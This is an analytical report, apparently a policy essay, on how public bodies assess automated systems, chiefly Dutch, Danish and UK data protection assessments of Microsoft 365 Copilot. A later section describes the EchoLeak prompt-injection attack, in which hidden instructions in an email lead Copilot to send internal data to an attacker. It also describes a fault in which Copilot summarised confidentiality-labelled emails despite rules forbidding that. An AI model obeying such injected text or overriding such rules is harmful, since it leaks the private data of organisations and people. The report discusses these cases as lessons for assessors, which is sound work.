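Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is a questionnaire that federal departments fill in to place an automated decision system at one of four impact levels, each with its own duties. At the two highest levels, for example, a person must make the final decision, so a department that had planned full automation would have to change its design. But staff who want to avoid the extra duties have a reason to understate a system's impact. An evaluation of Canada's assessment should therefore compare the answers with what each automated system does, as well as count the safeguards.

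Most decisions that visibly changed did so after a test or other measurement. The State Department chose its shielding after laboratory tests, and DHS dropped its tags after a field trial. British police chiefs raised the threshold for face searches after they saw error rates, and Essex Police paused its cameras after a study. Decisions that follow a test are probably better documented than decisions that follow a conversation, so the pattern may be weaker than it looks. Still, a manager can do much more with a finding such as "12 of 200 letters had the wrong deadline" than with a warning that "outputs may be inaccurate".

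### What a deployer can do about an upstream fault

The council can't retrain the model. The State Department was in a similar position because it had to use a contactless chip that followed the international standard. It decided not to change the chip's basic characteristics and reduced the risk by changing what surrounded the chip. A deployer can often do the same with a model, and it has other options too.

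| Response | What the council needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the product | A contract it hasn't signed or can leave, and another way to do the work | Staff may turn to public chatbots |
| Restrict its uses | Knowledge of where the fault occurs, and settings that enforce the limit | The fault may also occur in the permitted uses |
| Add a check | A correct answer to compare with, and staff time or software | The check may miss errors |
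| Switch supplier | A rival product on a different model, money, and time for new tests | The new model will have faults of its own |
| Press for a fix | Examples that the supplier can reproduce, and some bargaining power | The fix may be slow or cause new faults |

The EDPB's draft DPIA form lets the council record restrictions and checks as conditions of approval. Each condition needs an owner and a date, because otherwise the council may approve the assistant and forget the conditions.

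Suppose the council sends 10,000 letters about appeals each year and the model gets the deadline wrong in 1% of them, or 100 letters. If caseworkers catch 70% of the errors, 30 wrong letters still go out. If software instead inserts the deadline from the council's list of rules, almost no letters go out with the wrong deadline, though the software won't catch a made-up allegation in the next paragraph. The council could also stop using the assistant for appeals. If caseworkers take ten minutes to write each letter, they would spend about 1,670 hours a year on them, roughly one full-time job.

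The software check is the best choice here, but only because a deadline has one right answer that a computer can look up. If the model instead played down women's health problems when summarising files, no simple rule could correct that, and the council would do better to ban summaries of health information or choose another product.

Switching supplier helps only if the new product runs on a different model. Two software companies may rent the same model, so the council could pay to move its files and retrain its staff without removing the fault. It should therefore ask which model each product uses and run the same test enquiries on both before it decides.

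Deployers find it harder to press for a fix when the fault is further upstream. In some of the FRAIA pilots, outside developers answered technical questions and helped organisations understand the algorithms. Some developers complained that the sessions took a lot of time, which they would have to charge to the client. The software company behind the housing assistant could attend such a session and repair its own search tool. But it would have to ask the model developer to correct the model, and that developer may have thousands of other customers. Customers can gain some influence by negotiating together, as Dutch institutions did with Microsoft.

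Whatever its plans, the council should decide before the tests what result would stop the launch. The US-VISIT trial had a goal of 70%, so it was hard to present a result of 14% as a promising start. If the council agrees in advance to accept at most 2 wrong deadlines in 200 letters, a manager who wants to launch with 12 will have to argue openly for changing the limit. The limit can still be relaxed under pressure, as the police chiefs' higher threshold for face searches was after a month.

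### False assurance and the value of a record

A completed assessment could make things worse if people trust the product more because of it. Suppose the model would produce 100 faulty letters in a year, and caseworkers who are wary of the assistant catch 80 of them. The council then carries out an assessment that has a 20% chance of finding the fault and getting it fixed. If the assessor misses the fault and approves the assistant, caseworkers relax and catch only 50. The expected number of faulty letters sent to tenants is:

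- without the assessment: 100 − 80 = 20
- with it: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 50 = 40

In this invented case, the assessment doubles the harm. It would need a 60% chance of finding the fault to avoid increasing the harm (0.4 × 50 = 20). If caseworkers stayed as careful as before, even the weak assessment would help, because the expected number would fall to 16 (0.8 × 20). The danger depends a lot on what the council tells staff about the approval. Telling them "We tested 200 letters about appeals and nothing else" should keep them more alert than telling them "The assistant has passed its assessment".

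Straatman and colleagues worried that organisations would treat the FRAIA as a "checkbox". They stress that if a group concludes that an algorithm does disproportionate harm to people's rights, the organisation has a reason to change or stop it, but that finding no such harm isn't enough to justify going ahead. They consider the FRAIA insufficient as a tool for assurance.

Official statistics can give false assurance as well. In the same 2006 figures that made DHS look bad, the State Department reported complete or current PIAs for 151% of the systems that needed them. Bamberger and Mulligan attribute totals above 100% to a difference in terminology. A member of Congress who relied on the percentages would have thought the State Department's privacy work was far better than DHS's, although the State Department's passport PIA didn't mention the chip.

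The main reply to this worry is that even a bad written assessment gives other people something to act on. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Privacy Impact Assessments* that properly done PIAs force agencies to disclose privacy risks publicly. The UK regulator could make Snap improve its assessment of My AI because there was a document to criticise. For the same reason, CDT could point out how short the State Department's PIAs were. It wrote to Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice about them in May 2007, but told the Senate the following year that it had never received a reply.

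CDT's experience suggests that a record is of limited use unless somebody has the power to demand an answer. The 2,335 comments on the passport had more influence, but they responded to a proposed regulation, and US law gives the public a right to comment on those. The E-Government Act created no such right for PIAs. When a campaign group asked for draft PIAs on a system for screening airline passengers, a federal court let the government keep them secret because officials had written them before making a final decision, which is when outsiders could have helped most.

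Outsiders also have to be able to find the record. The Leadership Conference, an American civil rights coalition, complained in its *OMB Privacy Impact Assessment Comment* (2024) that some agencies bury their PIAs in disorganised lists and others release them only in response to a freedom of information request.

Deployers that use the same upstream model could share whole assessments as well as reports of faults. Straatman and colleagues suggest that municipalities with the same algorithm could reuse all or part of each other's assessments, perhaps with the supplier's help. Participants in the pilots often asked for a community where they could exchange experience, and a 2025 article by three researchers also calls for one, according to Utrecht University's *New publication on Responsible AI by Data School* (2025).

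Reuse could also spread false assurance if fifty councils copy one council's "low risk" rating without testing anything. It would be safer for them to rerun that council's test enquiries. If the first council also published its results, an adviser who helps tenants with appeals could read that, say, 12 of 200 letters had the wrong deadline, and check the date on the next letter a client brings in.

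## Microsoft 365 Copilot as assessed by several deployers

Public bodies have already shared assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot in this way. Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. Dutch and Danish government agencies, the IT cooperative of the Dutch universities, the English health service and the UK's data protection regulator have written DPIAs for it. All except the regulator's are umbrella DPIAs, in which one body assesses a supplier's product for many organisations and each organisation then assesses its own use.

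Copilot changed between 2024 and 2026, but the assessors examined much the same product, so the differences between their documents mostly reflect the assessors' methods.

### How Copilot produces an answer

When a caseworker asks Copilot in Word to summarise a tenant's complaints about damp, Copilot searches the files, emails and chats that the caseworker can open, adds relevant passages to the request, and may also search the web through Bing. A language model then writes the summary, and Microsoft's filters act on what the caseworker sees. One filter checks for harmful content. Another, the Workplace Harms filter, is meant to stop the model from judging employees from their messages at work.

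A wrong summary could come from any of these parts or from an outdated file. Microsoft controls the search and the filters and decides which models Copilot uses, while the council controls only its files, who can open them, and some settings.

Copilot also makes careless file permissions more dangerous. Before Copilot, a badly protected file might have stayed unnoticed for years because nobody knew where to look. Microsoft says Copilot shows people only what they could already open. But in *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, written for NHS England, Davenport (2025) points out that every user of NHS.net Connect, the health service's shared email and Office system, can open a file that somebody has set to "public". IBD's *Notitie DPIA MS Copilot* (2025), a note from the information security service for Dutch municipalities, gives a similar warning about files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing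 service.

### The Dutch advice of December 2024

SLM Rijk, a team in the Dutch justice ministry, deals with Microsoft, Google and Amazon on behalf of central government. It had used a DPIA to put pressure on Microsoft before. Rijksoverheid's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft* (2019) reports that SLM published a critical DPIA of Office in November 2018, after Microsoft agreed to a plan to change its products.

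In 2024, SLM and SURF, the IT cooperative behind EduGenAI, each assessed Copilot with help from the consultancy Privacy Company. They published the results in December, this time without an agreed plan. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo to government organisations, says that SLM had repeatedly asked Microsoft for safeguards and suggested some itself, but that Microsoft had not yet made any concrete commitments.

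The assessors found four high risks:

- Copilot produced false or incomplete information about people.
- People couldn't properly use their right to see the data that Microsoft held about them.
- Organisations had too little knowledge of, and control over, the data that Microsoft said it needed to run Copilot.
- Microsoft kept data about how people used the service for too long.

SLM attributed these risks mainly to Microsoft's lack of transparency. According to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, SURF's 213-page report also covered seven groups of smaller risks. SURF advised institutions not to use Copilot for now and promised to withdraw the advice if Microsoft dealt with the high risks. VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) gave school boards the same advice.

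SLM's advice was a little softer. It said organisations could not yet use Copilot in compliance with the GDPR, but existing pilots could continue if they stayed manageable. That could mean, for example, having enough internal supervision, no high-risk uses, and no use aimed at processing personal data. A council that wanted Copilot to draft letters to tenants would not have met the last of these criteria.

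The advice came too late to influence Microsoft's original design, but early enough for many customers to use it. University staff could use Copilot only if their institution allowed it (Erasmus Magazine, *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant*, 2025), so an institution could follow SURF's advice by doing nothing. For those institutions, the assessment met the first condition because it came in time and covered both the model's output and where the data went.

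SLM also began a FRAIA, the Dutch assessment of algorithms and fundamental rights, although the law didn't require one. It stopped partway through because the method was less suitable for a general-purpose system. The FRAIA questions work best for one algorithm with one purpose, such as selecting benefit claims for a check, whereas Copilot may be used for tasks as different as summarising a budget and drafting a dismissal letter. SLM decided to first look for additional methods and seek guidance from the EU's AI Office and the national regulator.

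### What the testers saw

Privacy Company's staff tested Copilot themselves instead of relying on Microsoft's description. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes the 217-page update that followed in September 2025. The testers ran Copilot on Windows, on macOS and in a browser, and intercepted the traffic between their computers and Microsoft. They recorded 208 types of telemetry event, which are messages software sends its maker about how people use it.

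The testers also found false or incomplete information about people, such as professors and politicians, in some of Copilot's answers. In one test, they gave Copilot access to ten articles in SharePoint and asked about international data transfers. It suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles, but all five had the same source reference, which led to one of the ten articles.

A hurried reader who clicked the reference would have reached a real article and might have taken it as proof that all five papers existed. Noticing the problem required comparing the titles, which Privacy Company did. Its work therefore met the third condition for this failure, at least in observing it and recognising it as a fault.

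The test doesn't show what caused the fault. The model may have invented the titles despite receiving a good article, the search may have supplied too little material, or the software that adds references may have attached the wrong one. A customer could partly separate these causes by giving the same article and question to a similar model rented directly.

Neither PPC Land nor Privacy Company's own summary of the update gives a number of prompts or an error rate, so the council can't use these examples to estimate how many of its own summaries would be wrong. Five bad answers out of 20 would concern it far more than five out of 2,000. People had known for years that language models invent references, but the testers found that Copilot still did so when it had real documents to work from, which many buyers might have expected to prevent the problem.

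### From high risk to medium

Talks between SLM and Microsoft started in January 2025. In a letter to SLM, Microsoft promised action on data retention by 4 April and said it wanted to enable SLM "to advise positively" on Copilot. It also wrote that it understood SLM would amend the DPIA to reflect that Microsoft had addressed the concerns. Microsoft wanted a better assessment, which the Dutch negotiators could offer. Such a bargain risks the assessor rewarding a promise before anyone has checked the result.

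By September, two of the four high risks had dropped to medium and the other two to low, according to Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). The update listed two medium and nine low risks in total. SURF no longer advised against using Copilot and instead recommended restraint, with a separate decision for each type of task.

PPC Land describes what Microsoft had done by then:

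| Problem | What Microsoft did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear data collection | Published fuller documentation | Customers still had to trust parts of it |
| Incomplete replies to people who asked for their data | Explained that some fields were empty because it collects nothing for them | Little, if the explanation is right |
| Long retention | Published its reasons for keeping diagnostic data for up to 18 months | The 18 months |
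| False or incomplete answers | Added a filter and promised changes to the screen that encourage checking | The changes were confidential and not yet in the product |

Microsoft published four sentences about the purpose of the Workplace Harms filter, and customers could not switch it off or adjust it. If a university employee asks Copilot to summarise a student's complaint about harassment by a supervisor, the filter could cause the summary to leave out the harassment.

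The accuracy risk rating fell from high to medium before Microsoft had released the promised interface changes. Privacy Company acknowledged that the measures were not yet enough to justify a low rating, or that it could not yet verify them. The medium rating may still have been reasonable, but it isn't evidence that Copilot made fewer mistakes. Showing that would require asking Copilot the same questions in December and September and counting the errors each time.

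Even the nine low ratings depended on institutions writing clear policies, blocking Copilot's access to Bing, choosing privacy-friendly settings and carefully monitoring the quality of work done with Copilot. SURF also asked institutions for copies of all complaints about inaccurate personal data or wrong filtering. It planned to reassess the risks after six months and warned that the medium risks could become high if Microsoft did too little.

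*DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's account of the next reassessment, in May 2026. SLM and SURF kept their recommendation, so responsible use remained possible, and they still rated accuracy and the 18-month retention as medium risks. Kimmijser, who leads Microsoft's Dutch public sector business, also calls Copilot the only AI product in the Netherlands with a full DPIA. SURF's DPIA of EduGenAI contradicts this, unless a DPIA of an unfinished service doesn't count as full.

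Microsoft thinks Copilot already satisfies the GDPR's accuracy rule, because it supports users rather than deciding for them, and users should review what it writes. Such review works well for a short email that a caseworker could have written from memory, but much less well for a summary of a 300-page file. The caseworker can check the summary properly only by reading the file, which is the work Copilot was supposed to save.

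### Denmark's 245 pages

Økonomistyrelsen's *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026) is the longest of these assessments. Økonomistyrelsen, which runs the Danish state's purchasing programme, wrote the DPIA with Statens It and with help from the government's law firm. Statens It provides IT to about 42,000 users in ministries, agencies and state-funded colleges. The second version is from 23 February 2026.

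The Danish assessors avoided the problem that stopped SLM's FRAIA by limiting their assessment to three uses. Staff may use Copilot to draft internal documents, such as minutes and speaking notes, and may ask it about things like holiday rules. Caseworkers may also use it to draft letters and decisions for citizens. Any other use, such as a chatbot that citizens talk to directly, needs a separate assessment.

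The last of the permitted uses closely resembles the council's housing assistant. A caseworker can select the documents Copilot should use, in which case an old appeals policy gets into the letter only if the caseworker picks it. The caseworker can also let Copilot search whole systems and select the documents, but if it finds the wrong policy, nobody may notice.

Økonomistyrelsen lists 11 risks, including false answers that lead to wrong decisions, unfair discrimination, staff who approve drafts without real review, and changes in Copilot's terms or functions that harm people. It concludes that safeguards reduce the overall risk to between low and medium, so the authorities needn't consult the data protection regulator.

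This list is much better than most DPIAs in the EDPS surveys would suggest. But the method section describes an international standard, meetings with Microsoft Denmark, material Microsoft supplied and Microsoft's written comments on drafts, and mentions no trial of Copilot's answers. The Danish assessors therefore appear to have predicted false answers without detecting any.

Numbers would have been useful here, because an official who reads "low to medium" can't tell whether the assessors expected two false statements about people a day or two hundred. If a tenth of the 42,000 users each asked Copilot ten questions a day, and one answer in 1,000 contained a false statement about somebody, there would be 42 false statements every working day.

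Microsoft's comments probably helped correct technical mistakes, since nobody outside the company knows the product as well. But Microsoft had an interest in a low rating, and the Danish description of the method, unlike the Dutch one, does not indicate that anyone checked the company's claims by intercepting the traffic. Økonomistyrelsen does plan continuing audits of Microsoft's processes. Its data protection officer particularly stressed that the safeguards depend heavily on the organisations that use Copilot, and warned that these organisations might in effect let it make decisions automatically.

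The assessors didn't ask citizens for their views. They argued that this would be impossible or disproportionately difficult because the people concerned are practically everyone in Denmark. But they could have asked a few dozen people who had recently received official letters, or an organisation that helps people appeal.

### The NHS, the ICO and Microsoft's template

NHS England ran a pilot and then updated its DPIA in July 2025 to make Copilot available across NHS.net Connect. Davenport lists five risks: unauthorised access, data breaches, misuse of data after a breach, staff who keep permissions they no longer need, and web searches that send data outside the UK and EU. The list does not include the risk that Copilot gives a wrong answer.

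The form did include a question about how the organisation would ensure that personal data were accurate. The reply covers phone numbers in the staff directory and the content of emails, but not text that Copilot generates. Davenport addresses generated text later, under information security, writing that users must check outputs for errors and bias. Copilot shows users a warning, and an acceptable use policy includes the same instruction to check. The policy also forbids clinical use, which rules out some of the most dangerous cases.

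The work of finding errors thus passed to local organisations and individual users. Microsoft tells customers to review what Copilot writes. NHS England leaves each hospital or surgery to decide on further uses, assess them and train staff, and makes individual users responsible for what they do with the outputs. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot template DPIA*, made for local health bodies to adapt, rightly tells them to assess different uses separately. But a small surgery could easily assume that someone at national level had tested Copilot's answers, while the national body assumes that the surgery will test them.

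The published NHS document also has gaps that a reader can spot without knowing about AI. It still lists the residual risk of web searches as "TBC", with the comment "Pending decision", although the head of the service approved this version in July 2025.

Assessors treated web search, for example, very differently. SURF told institutions to block it. Denmark allows it, but not for personal data from case files or staff records. NHS England had it switched on for everyone and hadn't finished assessing it.

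The UK regulator's own DPIA (ICO, 2024) was an early draft for a pilot with about 30 users. The ICO based its description on Microsoft's overview and privacy documents, which it attached as appendices. It planned to have a project team collect user feedback and to revise the assessment before any wider launch. Piloting first is sensible, but a pilot this small would probably miss rare errors.

Many other customers start from Microsoft's own template. *“Build Your Own” M365 Copilot DPIA templates* (Sahota, 2025) announced versions for companies and public bodies in June 2025. The templates contain structured information that customers can adapt, according to heise online's *Microsoft releases privacy aids for M365 and Copilot*. Microsoft's *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) broadly follows a sample from the Irish data protection regulator and leaves customers to add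 their own risks, safeguards and approvals.

Microsoft's template saves a lot of work on the parts that are the same for everyone, such as where Microsoft stores data, but a council that copies it will describe the product in the vendor's words. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, written by a consultant, reports that most Copilot DPIAs are either Microsoft's template without changes or internal documents that lack key elements. Consultants earn money by improving such documents, so this may be too pessimistic, but it fits what regulators found in other DPIAs.

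| Assessment | Tests of answers | Accuracy | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: SLM and SURF, with Privacy Company | Yes | High risk in 2024, medium since 2025 | Own tests, intercepted traffic, talks with Microsoft | Advice against use, then restrained use |
| Denmark: Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, with lawyers | None in the description of the method | One of 11 risks; overall risk low to medium | Microsoft's documents, meetings and comments; legal analysis | Three uses allowed |
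| NHS England | Feedback from a pilot | Left to users; not among the five risks | Microsoft's statements, NHS settings and policies | Available to local bodies that opt in |
| ICO (draft) | Pilot with about 30 users planned | For revision after the pilot | Microsoft's documents | Pilot |
| Microsoft's template | Left to the customer | Left to the customer | Microsoft's information | Left to the customer |

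Size alone doesn't explain who tested. The Danish state and the NHS are both very large customers, and both had access to expert help.

### Model, product or contract

Most of what these assessors found has little to do with the model. For example, Microsoft keeps diagnostic data for 18 months, a practice that doesn't depend on which model Copilot uses.

| Finding | Likely source | Who can change it |
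|---|---|---|
| Invented papers and false statements about people | Model and product together | Microsoft and the model developer |
| Filters that remove relevant facts | Product | Microsoft |
| A chat screen that makes guesses look like facts | Product | Microsoft |
| Long retention and unclear data collection | Product and contract | Microsoft, under pressure from customers |
| Staff who can find files they shouldn't see | File permissions | The deployer |
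| Answers based on outdated documents | The deployer's files | The deployer |

Only the first row might show a failure in the model itself, and even there the assessors didn't separate the model from the search and the references.

Microsoft can publish a missing document within weeks, but it can't promise that a language model will stop producing false information, so it offered a filter and a screen that encourages users to check the output. Accuracy was one of two risks still rated medium in May 2026. The other was the retention period, which Microsoft could shorten if it chose to, so the difficulty of fixing a model isn't the only reason risks remain.

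The second condition was the least well met. The improvements that Privacy Company and PPC Land describe do not include an error rate for Copilot's answers about people. Microsoft gave the Dutch assessors more information about the data it collects, but they found the false answers by questioning Copilot themselves.

### Changes after the assessments

Copilot soon changed. NHS England's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for Copilot Chat, a related tool that doesn't search an organisation's files by itself, names GPT-5.0 as the model in October 2025. Microsoft had included Copilot Chat in existing licences and rolled it out to all users, so NHS England was assessing a tool it hadn't set out to buy.

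In January 2026, Anthropic became one of the companies that process Copilot customers' data for Microsoft. *Anthropic Becomes Microsoft Subprocessor* (2026), another consultant's guide, explains that Microsoft typically gives customers 30 days to object to such a change and treats silence as acceptance. The guide estimates that a customer can update an existing DPIA in half a day to a day. In that time the customer can correct the diagram of where data go, but can't find out whether another company's model makes different mistakes.

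Copilot's settings also change. TechRadar's *This new Microsoft 365 Copilot feature* explains how to switch off "flex routing", which Microsoft describes as flexible processing at busy times. TechRadar thought the feature could put customers' GDPR compliance in doubt. An administrator who had followed SURF's list of settings in September 2025 would still have had to find this setting separately.

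The Dutch bodies handled this better than most by assessing Copilot three times in about 18 months. The Danish assessors also listed changed functions as a risk and updated their document within three months. But the September 2025 update describes Copilot before Anthropic joined, and its examples of false answers may no longer be typical. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes.

### Security faults that became public later

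The consultant's guide *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists two security faults that can be used to check what the assessors foresaw: EchoLeak, from June 2025, and one that Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, from January 2026.

EchoLeak was a form of prompt injection. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send internal information to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything. The attack exploited both the model, which treated text in an email as a command, and the product, which gave the model the outsider's email and a way to send data out.

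CW1226324 was a simpler mistake in the product. Copilot summarised emails with a confidentiality label, even where customers had set rules to prevent that.

Neither fault appears among the four high risks in the Netherlands, the 11 risks in Denmark or the five at NHS England. Davenport listed data breaches, but as a result of loose permissions. The NHS document dates from late July 2025, weeks after EchoLeak became public, yet it lists protection against prompt injection among Microsoft's safeguards and doesn't mention the attack. It also relies on labels to keep Copilot away from sensitive files. The January fault affected emails rather than files, but the same kind of safeguard failed.

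It would be harsh to blame the assessors for missing either one. Professional security researchers search for such attacks full time, and a fault in how Copilot reads labels may appear or disappear with a software update. But an assessor who lists a supplier's safeguard could at least test it. The NHS could label an invented document, ask Copilot about its contents every week, and investigate if Copilot ever reveals them.

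### What changed because of the assessments

The Copilot case is better evidence for the fifth condition than most, because Microsoft's letter links its commitments directly to the concerns in the DPIA. Microsoft might eventually have published fuller documentation anyway, but it gave SLM a date for doing so. The improvements also helped other customers.

SURF and SLM have had similar results with other suppliers. Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reports that SURF found 14 high risks in Profit, a widely used personnel and payroll system, and that its maker, AFAS, changed the software. Techzine's *Google Cloud krijgt DPIA-goedkeuring en mag in publieke sector gebruikt worden* (2026) reports that SLM cleared Google Cloud for central government once no high privacy risks remained. These results are good for privacy, but they aren't evidence that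 the method can get a model repaired.

The effect on individual deployers is harder to see. In February 2025, the association of Dutch municipalities reported in a headline that municipalities were reconsidering Copilot. PONT Data&Privacy's *Privacy risico's voor Microsoft Copilot in kaart* (2025) found that the article concerned only Amsterdam, which had decided not to start a planned pilot. An earlier version had wrongly reported that the city had stopped one. The timing suggests that the DPIA played a part, but one cancelled pilot is a small effect when the Netherlands has over 300 municipalities.

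Deployers often give other considerations more weight. In October 2026, a reader asked the magazine of Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences why the university allowed only Copilot, and in a limited form, when a comparison of AI tools had rated it poorly on privacy. *Ik vraag dit voor een vriend* (van Gameren, 2026) reports the head of IT's reply that the university had first made Copilot available because it came with its Microsoft 365 package. The Dutch benefits agency UWV stopped using a French alternative, Mistral's Le Chat, and continued a temporary Copilot trial. *UWV kan door met Microsoft Copilot, na stopzetten Mistral* (Monterie, 2026) describes questions about dependence on American technology and a minister's answer that the trial met the security requirements. Neither explanation covers how often either assistant gets a benefit claimant's details wrong.

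### Could an ordinary council do the same?

The Dutch assessors negotiated for a large group of customers, hired specialists, tested the product and published their findings. Denmark did the same, except that it apparently didn't test the product, and it produced a long and thoughtful list of possible problems. Four assessments are too few to be sure, but testing seems to matter most for knowing what changes to ask for, and buying power for getting the supplier to make them.

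A single council can't repeat the negotiations, because Microsoft would lose very little if one housing office refused to buy. Intercepting Copilot's traffic also requires specialists. But councils can make a full assessment affordable by sharing it. If one cost €150,000, a hundred councils would each pay €1,500.

The council can repeat the tests of Copilot's answers, which matter most for finding faults in the model. Two caseworkers could write fifty questions they already know the answers to, about policies, closed cases and colleagues, then put them to Copilot and mark the results. For each error, they would check whether Copilot had used an old policy or contradicted the right one. This needs no special access and takes perhaps two days.

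Umbrella DPIAs leave room for each organisation to add its own assessment. De Ranitz's *Microsoft Update* describes the Dutch assessment as support for organisations' own DPIAs, and Økonomistyrelsen tells each Danish authority to add its own uses and ask its own data protection officer. But an umbrella assessor could make the local part much more useful by including a starter set of test questions, with marking instructions, next to the list of settings. Each council would replace the names and policies in the questions with its own.

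If twenty universities each sent SURF the answers Copilot gave to the same fifty questions, along with their complaints, SURF could tell Microsoft at their next meeting how many of the 1,000 answers were wrong.
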